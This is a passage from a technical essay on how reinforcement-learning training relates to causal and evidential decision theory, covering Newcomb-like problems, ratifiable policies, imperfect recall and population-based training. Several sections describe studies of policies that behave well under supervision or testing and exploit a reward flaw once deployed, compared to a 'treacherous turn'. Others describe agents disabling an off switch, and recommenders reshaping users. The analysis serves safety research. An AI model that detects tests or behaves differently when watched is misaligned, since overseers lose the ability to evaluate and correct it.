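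Which model fits an actual AI system depends on where the system's randomness comes from. Bell and colleagues argue that a predictor with access to an AI's source code could know the probability of each action while the AI still draws its actions pseudo-randomly. A predictor that also had the random number generator's seed could predict which action the AI would draw.

Changing what the training log records can also reverse the answer, even with the same weights, predictor and payoffs. Suppose the predictor runs the policy once as a simulation and fills the box if that run one-boxes. The return is then 10 if the simulated run one-boxed, plus 5 if the real run two-boxed. If the log contains only the real action, the average step is −5p(1 − p), as before. If it also contains the simulated action, as an earlier step of the same episode, that action gets credit for the 10, and the average step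 becomes 10p(1 − p) − 5p(1 − p) = +5p(1 − p). Similarly, in counterfactual mugging, logging the copy's answer on heads as the agent's own action changes the average step from −$50 × p(1 − p) to +$4,950 × p(1 − p). Cooper and colleagues describe a similar reversal in reasoning, in which a causal reasoner one-boxes because it may be the simulation.

One-step Q-learning and SARSA still learn to two-box even when the simulation is logged. The simulated and real steps look the same to the policy, so they share table entries. The target for the simulated step is its reward, which is zero, plus the value of the next state. That value comes from the shared entries and is on average the same whether or not the simulated run one-boxed, so the extra 10 is never credited to one-boxing. A learner that credits each action with the whole return that follows it doesn't have this problem.

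These reversals make it misleading to call action-level credit causal. It estimates E[return | a, π], the average return after action a under policy π. If the predictor reads only the policy, the action gives no further information about the box, and this average equals the one CDT uses. If the predictor foresees which action will be drawn, the action is evidence about the box, and the learner one-boxes even though the action has no effect on the contents. CDT recommends two-boxing with both predictors. On the as-if reading, the optimizer is therefore closer to EDT applied to single acts by an agent that already knows its own policy. Oesterheld's learner, which repeats what has worked, fits the same description.

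### Ratifiable policies

Because the learner compares actions while holding the current policy fixed, it can converge only to a *strongly ratifiable* policy if it keeps exploring. Every action that such a policy takes with positive probability is among the best available while the policy is in force. The name comes from *ratificationism*, the philosophical view that, roughly, a rational decision leads only to acts that still look best once the agent has made the decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act.

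Their main theorem has two conditions. In the limit, the learner must almost always choose an action that is best, or very nearly best, by its own estimates. And if its policy converges, its estimates must converge to the true values under that policy. Under these conditions, if the policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. This is because if some other action were better under the limiting policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would move away from that policy.

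Tabular Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if the learner tries every action infinitely often, the learning rates are suitable, and the environment is *continuous*, meaning that rewards and transitions don't jump when the policy changes slightly. Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, so a learner that meets the conditions cannot converge to the optimal policy. A strongly ratifiable policy can be poor even when the optimal policy is also strongly ratifiable. In one coordination game, an agent plays against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* yields half as much as always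 choosing *a*, but it is strongly ratifiable because an agent that switches alone gets nothing.

If the learner stops exploring, the theorem gives only *weak* ratifiability, which requires the actions the policy takes to be equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this requirement, including always one-boxing, so a learner that never tries two-boxing could stay at the optimum. Something similar can happen with policy gradients, because the average step of −5p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99 it is about a twenty-fifth of its size at p = 0.5, so a policy that is almost certain to one-box when training starts may still be one-boxing after a short run.

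Some optimal policies aren't even weakly ratifiable. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, both actions lose 100 × (p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first action, and the first action also earns a bonus of 1. The optimal policy is p = 101/200, but the first action is still better by 1 there, so a value-based learner would keep increasing p.

Other researchers have drawn the same distinction while studying deployed systems. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, deals with policies that change their own environment, as a recommender system changes its users' tastes. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it creates, which is close to being ratifiable. It is *performatively optimal* if no other policy would earn more in the environment it would create itself. The paper shows that repeated retraining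 converges to a stable policy under assumptions about how the environment responds. In Newcomb's problem, each round of retraining would take the current rate of full boxes as given, so the first round would already produce two-boxing.

In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026), a policy is locally stable exactly when no change to its action probabilities has a positive first-order effect on the return, with the environment held fixed. The sampled estimator measures this fixed-environment part of the gradient, so ordinary policy gradient training aims at stable policies rather than optimal ones. Similarly, *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) proves that when several agents each follow their own policy gradient in a restricted class of games, the best iterate of training comes close to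 a performatively stable equilibrium.

### Policies that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it predicts the agent will be. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death reads the policy and chooses each city with the same probability as the policy does, and the agent gets a reward of 10 for escaping. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. This policy is also optimal, with an average reward of 5.

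An ε-greedy learner cannot converge to this policy, because at any moment it strongly favours one city. Once Death follows it there, the other city looks better, so it switches, and Death follows again. The learner's average reward is close to 0 because Death responds to its current, nearly deterministic policy, even though in the long run it may choose each city about half the time, as the optimal policy would.

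A softmax learner can mix evenly, but it can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues construct the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and only one strongly ratifiable policy, an even mix of the three. Near this mix, the rewards push the learner away. They prove that the policy almost surely never converges if the learner keeps exploring, uses the same learning rate for every action, and responds to value differences ever more sharply, as softmax does when its temperature falls to zero.

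Bell and colleagues also study learners whose policies become nearly deterministic but never settle. In single-state problems, if the long-run frequencies of such a learner's actions converge, then for any two actions with positive frequency, always taking one must earn the same as always taking the other. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so such a learner cannot alternate between them forever at fixed frequencies.

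Their experiments suggest that convergence is often possible in practice. They changed Death in Damascus so that an agent who meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. If the policy goes to Aleppo with probability x, then Aleppo is worth 10 − 5x and Damascus 10x. These are equal at x = 2/3, which is both the optimal policy and the only ratifiable one. The researchers ran softmax learners for 5,000 rounds each, with a temperature that fell as n^−α, where n is the number of rounds so far. They did 20,000 runs for each value of α in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 for each value between 0.5 and 0.55 in steps of 0.005. Learners reliably reached the mixed policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the curve of success rates had a clear kink at α = 0.5.

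Learners did less well at loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent draws its throw from the learner's own policy and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always throwing rock is optimal, since every game is then a draw, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper beats an opponent who always throws rock. Mixing evenly is ratifiable and averages −3. In five runs each, softmax and ε-greedy learners kept cycling among the three throws, and the ε-greedy learners' cycles grew longer over time. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that neither kind of learner converges in this game.

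Mandal shows that a weaker kind of stability can always be achieved if the system uses a mixture of policies, drawing one at random before each episode from those it used during training. A suitable learning algorithm can make this mixture locally stable to any desired accuracy, even if small changes in policy can cause abrupt changes in the environment. The mixture may still be far from *globally* stable, meaning that some quite different policy would do much better, on average, in the environments that the mixture brings about. In Mandal's example, perfect local stability is possible, but every mixture is far from globally stable. Even a globally stable policy can do poorly, as two-boxing does in Newcomb's problem, because the comparison between policies holds the environments fixed.

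### When something else changes the action

Bell and colleagues' theorem applies equally to Q-learning and SARSA. The choice between them can matter a lot when the executed action differs from the one the policy chose, for example because a supervisor intervened or a motor failed. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study environments where the probability of each executed action depends on the state and on the whole policy.

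Their main experiment resembles Newcomb's problem, with a supervisor as the predictor. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 or 3, and aborting gives −3. When the agent enters reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort.

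Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, for 10 million steps per run. Two were forms of SARSA that differ in the next action they use for the target. *Virtual Sarsa* samples it from the policy, while *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action actually executed. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chooses to enter | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average reward |
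|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning does poorly because when the supervisor substitutes an abort, the log shows an abort, and the −3 counts against aborting. Exploiting keeps the value of 3 that it earned when it went through, so the policy keeps choosing it and the supervisor keeps stopping it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if nobody modified any actions, provided that every action keeps occurring in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the current one. It learns that entering reality leads to aborts and avoids it, but it doesn't learn to behave well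 in the simulation. In some environments, no policy satisfies Empirical Sarsa's equations.

An optimizer that scores whole policies isn't necessarily safer. The evolution strategy, which does this, is the only one of the four to find the policy with the highest return. That policy behaves honestly in the simulation, so the supervisor lets it exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until the stakes are higher. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their lower reward, because the policies they produce make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

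Two smaller tests, with 15 runs per algorithm, show the same trade-off. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might interrupt it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the switch alone but drink the whisky, and Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy do the reverse. Earlier researchers had suggested that the behavior depends on whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, as SARSA does, or of a better one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns the value of its own policy but behaves like Q-learning.

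### Restoring the missing term

An optimizer can recover the full gradient by trying slightly different policies and comparing their returns. In Newcomb's problem, policies that one-box with probability p + δ and p − δ differ in return by 10δ, and dividing by the difference in probability, 2δ, gives the correct slope of 5. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) builds an algorithm on such comparisons and proves that it gets close to a performatively optimal policy with a polynomial amount of computation.

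The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly to the policy and a bonus for policy randomness that is large relative to the environment's sensitivity. In practice, the method also requires a new response from the predictor, or the population of users, to every trial policy, which is easy to get in a simulator but slow and possibly harmful with real people.

Basu and colleagues keep action-level credit and add the two missing terms. They compared their algorithm with two methods designed to reach stability, using 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations in a small grid world. Their algorithm reached an average return of about 18, while the older of the two methods stayed near 0 with an almost unchanging policy. This result comes from a single toy environment. The algorithm also needs a differentiable description of how transitions and rewards respond to the weights. Writing such a description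 for Newcomb's problem would require already knowing that the box's contents depend on p.

The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* has this knowledge from the start. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a decision theory for agents that cannot assign a definite probability to every possibility. Such an agent works with a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value across that set. In the paper's Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold 1 and 10, and the predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing with an accuracy between 0.5 (pure guessing) and 1. One-boxing is optimal when the accuracy exceeds 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the optimal policy both above and below this threshold.

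The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and the paper notes that it had nothing to learn in this setting. It succeeded because it compared whole policies using a correct model of how the prediction depends on them. Since everything was specified, the worst-case rule had no ambiguity to act on, and an agent that maximized ordinary expected value over policies would one-box at the same accuracies. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an infra-Bayesian agent could learn from its own rewards that the box's contents depend on its policy.

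## When a causal reasoner follows the policy-level optimum

An agent can follow the ex ante optimal policy without comparing policies. In many problems where CDT seems to conflict with that policy, a causal reasoner who evaluates one act at a time will still follow it. To do so, the reasoner must be uncertain where it is in the episode, or whether it is the real agent or a copy, and must assign the right probability to each possibility.

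### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver is the standard example. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember passing one, so the same rule must apply at both. In reinforcement learning terms, the driver is a policy without memory that may receive the same observation twice in an episode. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* classes the case as a Newcomb-like problem because the two decisions are correlated, only because the driver has a poor memory.

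Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver continues with probability x, drawing afresh at each exit, the expected return is

x(1 − x) × 4 + x² × 1 = 4x − 3x².

The slope, 4 − 6x, is zero at x = 2/3, where the return is 4/3. An optimizer that scores whole policies over enough episodes will therefore favour a policy that continues with probability 2/3.

To see whether this policy still looks right on the road, we need the driver's self-locating belief. The driver reaches the first exit in every episode and the second in two thirds of them, so the expected numbers of visits are 1 and 2/3. *Generalized thirding* sets credence in proportion to expected visits, which gives 3/5 to the first exit and 2/5 to the second. (The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. A coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once, on heads, or twice, on tails, without remembering the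 first time. On waking, a thirder gives heads a probability of 1/3.)

A causal reasoner evaluates the present act and assumes that it will follow the policy at any later exit:

- exiting: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Neither act is better, so the driver has no reason to depart from the policy.

This agreement depends on pairing the right beliefs with the right decision theory. Suppose the driver keeps the credences of 3/5 and 2/5 but assumes that the probability it picks now will also apply at the next exit. It then wants to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) note that the only self-consistent policy on this assumption is to exit with probability 5/9. That policy earns 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

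An evidential reasoner also assumes that it will act alike at both exits, but it can reach the optimum with a different belief rule, *generalized double halving*. Under this rule, an agent takes the ordinary probability of each complete course of events, given that the agent makes its present observation at least once, and doesn't count a course of events twice if it contains two visits. Since the driver reaches an exit in every episode, an evidential driver maximizes 4x − 3x² and continues with probability 2/3. The same behaviour therefore fits CDT with one set of beliefs and EDT with another.

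Game theorists have disagreed about whether the causal driver's assumption is reasonable. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent, because a driver at one exit controls only what happens there. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off event when identical circumstances will come up later. They agree with the economist Ken Binmore that the matter will stay mysterious without "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study".

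When a network samples its actions, a different random draw at one exit doesn't affect the draw at the next, as the causal driver assumes, but a change to the weights alters the probabilities at both exits, as the evidential driver assumes. The two drivers' calculations agree for small changes in probability.

### One-off deviations and the slope of the return

Suppose an optimizer raises x, the probability of continuing, by a tiny amount ε. The chance that this changes the act at both exits in the same episode is of order ε², which is negligible. To first order, the effect on the return is therefore the effect of changing one act, summed over the exits where the change might occur. Under generalized thirding, continuing at an exit is better than exiting by (4 − 6x)/(1 + x) for any x. Multiplying this by the expected number of visits, 1 + x, gives 4 − 6x, the slope of the return.

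In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues prove the general version for agents with imperfect recall. For any observation and action,

slope of the return in the action's probability = expected visits to the observation × causal value of the action.

A *causal equilibrium* is a policy from which a causal reasoner with thirding beliefs would see no gain in deviating once, at any observation it might actually receive. The equation implies that causal equilibria are exactly the policies satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order test for an optimum under constraints. A policy passes this test if no small shift of probability from one action to another raises the return to first order. Every ex ante optimal policy passes and is therefore a causal equilibrium, as Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved in 1997.

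*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) connects this result with the debate about updatelessness. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, and SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding. Taylor's environments have states, actions and observations, and the policy can use only the current observation. They include counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent.

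In the training setup described earlier, the copy receives the request on heads and the real policy receives it on tails. An agent that cannot tell which one it is gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. Paying gains $10,000 if the agent is the copy and loses $100 if it is real, so the causal value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The agent expects one request per episode, so this value equals the slope of the return. CDT recommends refusing only if the agent is sure that it is the real one and that the coin landed tails.

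The policy gradient theorem contains the same product of visits and values. In a log of many driving episodes, 3/5 of the decisions come from the first exit, so an optimizer that learns from randomly drawn decisions weights the exits as a thirder would. If it credits each decision with the whole return that follows, it moves towards x = 2/3.

One-step SARSA again goes wrong because of its shared table entries. Its estimates for exiting and continuing are equal when the driver continues with probability 1/3. The first exit then accounts for 3/4 of visits, so the estimate for exiting is 1/4 × 4 = 1 and the estimate for continuing is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 1. The 3/4 is multiplied by the shared estimate of 1 for the next exit, but the true value of reaching the second exit under this policy is 3. The average return is only 1, no better than always continuing.

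### Is gradient training updateless?

Gradient training may miss the best policy overall because it can stop at any policy that a causal reasoner would accept. The driver's problem has only one such policy, but a small addition to the problem changes that.

Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that the driver values the trip at 4/3 before setting out but expects a payoff of 8/5 at an exit. The driver would then refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop, although it seemed fair before the trip. Suppose the offer is 3/2 and available at both exits. A driver who always accepts earns 3/2 per episode, which is more than 4/3. But a causal reasoner who expects to follow the old policy declines, because 3/2 is less than 8/5.

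Gradient training declines too. If the driver accepts with probability ε at each exit and otherwise follows the old policy, the return is

4/3 − ε/6 + ε²/3.

For small ε the return falls, because occasionally accepting at the second exit gives up a position worth 2. The return climbs back to 4/3 only at ε = 1/2 and reaches 3/2 at ε = 1. An optimizer that starts from the old policy and follows the slope will never learn to accept, but one that tests "always accept" as a separate candidate will adopt it immediately.

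Some causal equilibria aren't local optima. In one game from Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper, an agent faces two decision points it can't tell apart, and can earn 5 only by going left at the first and right at the second. A third action ends the game with nothing. Always taking that third action is a causal equilibrium worth 0, because deviating at only one decision point still earns nothing, although the best policy earns 5/4. An evidential reasoner would see the gain from mixing left and right, but it can get stuck at a different policy, worth 1, because it changes its response to only one observation at a time. Every ex ante optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither statement holds in reverse.

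Gradient training is therefore only partly updateless. It averages over all the situations the policy might be in before changing it, so it doesn't update on the current observation in the way that makes an agent refuse Omega. But it compares the policy only with very similar policies. Taylor describes an updateless agent as a causal agent with an additional method for ensuring that its policy is globally optimal, and following the gradient doesn't ensure this.

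Supplying the ex ante optimum is hard in general because finding it is NP-hard, even when the agent has only one kind of observation and an episode has at most three moves. By contrast, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, list the search for a causal equilibrium as solvable in polynomial time if moderate precision is enough. They also argue that imperfect-recall problems matter in practice for AI, since developers may make a system forget private data or run many copies of it that don't know what the others have just seen.

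The best evidence on how much return a method loses in practice by stopping at a stationary point is the 2026 benchmark study by Tewolde and colleagues. It covers 61 problems of three types: agents tested in simulation before deployment, searches under privacy rules, and randomly generated decision trees. The global solver mentioned earlier finished only 17 of them within the time limit, which was usually four hours. The most reliable gradient method reached a stationary point to high precision in 60.

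In most of the problems where the solver found the optimum, the gradient-based methods reached the same value, including in all the simulation problems that the solver finished. In one random tree with about 12,200 nodes, however, the optimum was 1.00 and the methods' median results over 12 random starts ranged from 0.90 to 0.97. The researchers also construct problems in which these methods do arbitrarily badly. In one family of single-choice problems, the return is (xᵏ − 0.1)²/0.1. With k = 10, nearly 80% of random starting points lead to x = 0, where the return is 0.1, although x = 1 yields 8.1.

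This evidence supports treating gradient training as roughly updateless in problems like the simulation ones. But it concerns the shape of the return rather than learning, because the algorithms calculated exact slopes from a complete description of each problem. A learner that estimates slopes from episodes faces sampling noise, and in a policy-dependent environment its estimate may also omit a term of the gradient.

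One of the simulation examples shows what a poor equilibrium might look like in a tested AI system. Before deployment, a tester simulates the agent up to twice, going ahead with each simulation with probability 4/5. The agent cannot tell a test from deployment. If it ever behaves badly in a test, it gets nothing. Once deployed, it gets 10 for bad behaviour and 1 for good. If it behaves well with probability g, its expected return is

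(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g).

The best policy behaves well about 55% of the time and earns about 2.43. But always behaving badly is also a causal equilibrium, with a return of 2. An agent with that policy assigns a credence of 4/5 to being in a test, but it expects little benefit from passing because it expects to fail the next one. Only a policy that starts out behaving well less than about 2% of the time would move toward this equilibrium. This is consistent with the good results on the simulation problems.

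### Newcomb's problem with a possible simulation

Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to predictors. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts by running a copy of the agent, an agent facing the boxes may be that copy. Taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it if the agent is the copy, and forgoes the $1,000 in the transparent box if the agent is the real one. With a credence of 1/2 in each, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

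Their next case is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails it runs a copy and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. Ex ante, one-boxing earns $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. On average there is one real decision and half a simulated one, so a thirder gives a credence of 1/3 to being the copy. One-boxing is then better by

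1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

Multiplied by the 1.5 expected decisions, this gives $499,000, exactly the difference between the two ex ante returns.

A *halver* assigns credence 1/2 to each result of the coin toss and divides its credence in tails equally between being the copy and being the real agent, so its credence in being the copy is 1/4. It also one-boxes with Nozick's amounts. If the transparent box held $400,000, one-boxing would still be ex ante optimal, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. The thirder would still one-box, but the halver would not, because its expected gain from one-boxing ($250,000) would be less than its expected loss ($300,000).

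The same method gives the correct slope, 5, in Bell and colleagues' version, where the predictor in effect runs one simulation. If the reasoner has a credence of 1/2 that it is being simulated, the causal advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 per decision. Multiplying this by the expected number of decisions, two, gives 5. A causal reasoner with this credence accounts for the term that the usual policy gradient estimator leaves out.

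Most predictors do not literally run copies. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as it does, whatever the mechanism, and ask how far this can go. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in which a drug makes Theodora face the choice twice without remembering. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

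F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three copies of Dorothea each time, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is simulated.

Given these beliefs, a causal reasoner can accept the ex ante optimal policy, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time. It can also accept always defecting, or cooperating about 36% of the time. The 36% policy has the *lowest* expected return of any policy, but a causal reasoner who already expects to follow it has no reason to deviate. Under gradient training, however, any small disturbance moves the optimizer away from this policy, because the return rises on either side of it.

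An exact simulation model exists only if F is a polynomial of a suitable form. For other smooth dependences, a rule called *generalised generalised thirding* uses the fact that CDT, like the slope, depends only on what small changes would do. The rule weights each decision that depends on the agent by how often it occurs and how strongly it responds to a change in the agent's policy, so a decision that responds strongly counts as several copies and one that responds weakly counts as a fraction of a copy. If every dependence is differentiable, a causal reasoner with these beliefs provably accepts a policy exactly when no small change to it would raise the ex ante return to first order. The ex ante optimum is always among the accepted policies.

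### Where the agreement breaks down

The proof requires the predictor's response to depend smoothly on the policy's probabilities. Suppose the transparent box holds 5, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box only if the policy one-boxes with probability at least 1/2. The best policy one-boxes exactly half the time and earns 12.5. A causal reasoner will mix like this only if both acts look equally good, so the chance that it is in the predictor's simulation must exactly offset the 5 it gives up by one-boxing if it is real. If the transparent box holds 6 instead, one-boxing half the time is still best, but the two acts would look equally good only if the agent changed its belief about whether it is in the simulation because the amount of money changed.

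Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in at least one problem with such a jump, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs makes the ex ante optimum acceptable under CDT. They call a rule reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, believes that its act influences that copy's act, and gives no credence to situations that cannot occur.

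Copies must also randomize independently. Suppose the absent-minded driver uses a random number generator that restarts from the same seed at each exit. The driver then does the same thing at both exits and can never get home, so the best policy is always to continue, for a return of 1. At an exit, a driver with this policy gives each location a credence of 1/2 and expects 0.5 × 4 = 2 from exiting once, so it wants to deviate. This is Piccione and Rubinstein's original paradox, in which the driver could not randomize. Always exiting isn't stable either, because a driver who expects to exit next time would gain 4 by continuing now. A network that always takes its most probable action has the same problem.

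Copies that can tell themselves apart pose a further difficulty. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear differently coloured shoes, each knows which twin it is, and an ordinary causal reasoner defects even if their policies match perfectly. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by letting an agent give credence to being someone whose observations differ from its own. This works mathematically but is strained as an account of belief, since an agent looking at red shoes has to treat it as a real possibility that it is the twin in blue ones. The credences then look more like weights chosen to make CDT give the ex ante answer than like opinions about the world.

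### Would a trained policy hold such beliefs?

These theorems support only an as-if attribution. A policy trained on the driver's problem may store the number 2/3 and compute nothing else.

If a policy did learn to estimate its location, training would probably produce something like thirding. Over 100 episodes, the log contains about 100 decisions at the first exit and 67 at the second. A network trained to guess the exit at each recorded decision would do best by assigning the first exit a probability of 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein define consistent beliefs the same way, as long-run proportions of visits.

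By the same reasoning, a policy would learn to take seriously the possibility that it is being simulated only if its training data includes simulated decisions. If the predictor runs its copies elsewhere and the training data contains only real decisions, the policy learns zero credence in being a copy, and a causal reasoner with that credence two-boxes. The policy could still arrive at the simulation argument by reasoning about how predictors work, but its training data would be evidence against that argument.

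Training also rewards a policy for learning any cue that resolves its uncertainty about whether it is being tested. In the example with the tester, the best policy that cannot recognize a test earns a return of about 2.43. A policy that recognizes tests can behave well in all of them and badly once deployed, and earn 10. Tewolde and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions software, which detected when a car was being tested. Once a causal reasoner has learned to tell tests from deployment, it no longer has a reason to behave well after deployment.

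The offer of 3/2 suggests a test of which description fits a policy that reasons. If training never included such an offer, a causal reasoner with thirding beliefs who treats its old policy as fixed should decline it at an exit, because it values carrying on at 8/5. An evidential reasoner with double halving and an updateless reasoner should both accept. If training included the offer, declining is weaker evidence of causal reasoning, since gradient training can produce a policy that declines without reasoning about location.

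## Outer loops around agents that learn

In the cases so far, one fixed optimizer trained the policy. Often another process adjusts or replaces that optimizer, so training has three levels. The current policy picks actions. A learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, changes the policy after each step or episode. A *meta-optimizer* changes the learning algorithm, or selects which learners continue, based on their performance. The two upper levels can push the same policy in opposite directions because they respond to different consequences of its actions.

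All three levels appear in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), where the update rule is itself learned. In each of many "lifetimes", a new agent updates its weights θ using a shared rule with parameters η, and the meta-optimizer adjusts η across lifetimes. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that a discovered rule called DiscoRL can match or surpass hand-designed policy gradient objectives on the Atari, Procgen and Crafter game benchmarks.

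### Population-based training

A simpler meta-optimizer leaves the update rule alone and selects among learners. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train many networks in parallel, each with its own *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate. Each network goes through a cycle:

1. It takes a number of ordinary gradient steps.
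2. The system measures its performance on the metric that the designers care about, which may differ from the loss that the gradient follows.
3. If it is doing badly compared with the rest, it discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a better network.
4. The system randomly perturbs the copied hyperparameters, and training continues.

The third step of population-based training (PBT) copies weights, so PBT selects among whole policies as well as among settings. It does this while the policies are still learning.

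Copying can reward effects that the learner's own update leaves out. Suppose the update credits each action only with the reward at the same step, and some action also improves the learner's situation at the next step. The update gives the action no credit for this improvement, but the learner still collects a higher reward at the next step, whatever it does there, and its measured performance rises. Another learner that copies its weights also copies the tendency to take the helpful action.

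The meta-optimizer can also favor short-term improvement. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes PBT as greedy. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training. The benefit appears late, and networks trained with PBT can finish with worse performance than networks trained on such a schedule.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

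*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether an outer loop can make short-sighted learners act for the sake of later rewards. Its motivating example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Designers may hope that a learner that counts only immediate rewards will not try to change its users. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there.

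In their main test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that cooperates with a constant probability c therefore earns (c − 1)/2 per step on average, which is 0 if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects. The slope of this average in c is +1/2, and it splits into two terms as it did in Newcomb's problem. Cooperating more often now contributes −1/2, and having cooperated more often at the previous step contributes +1. A learner with discount factor γ = 0 ignores all later rewards, so it measures only the −1/2 term.

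The policy is a single number θ, which determines the probability of defecting. The learner updates θ using REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, with a discount factor of γ = 0. When the researchers add population-based training (PBT), it ranks the learners every T steps by their reward on the last step alone, then replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The populations contain 10, 100 or 1,000 learners.

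The learners almost always ended up defecting without PBT, as the designers of a short-sighted agent would want. When PBT was added, large populations often learned to cooperate, although it changed neither the rewards nor the learners' own update rule. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which contain more unusual learners for PBT to copy, and when PBT copied at shorter intervals.

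A supervised version of the test gave the same pattern. The learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, so the best prediction for each at the current step is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step. This raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 now and lowers it by σ², the other number's usual variance, one step later. Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, but PBT with a large population often did.

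### Longer horizons and correlations

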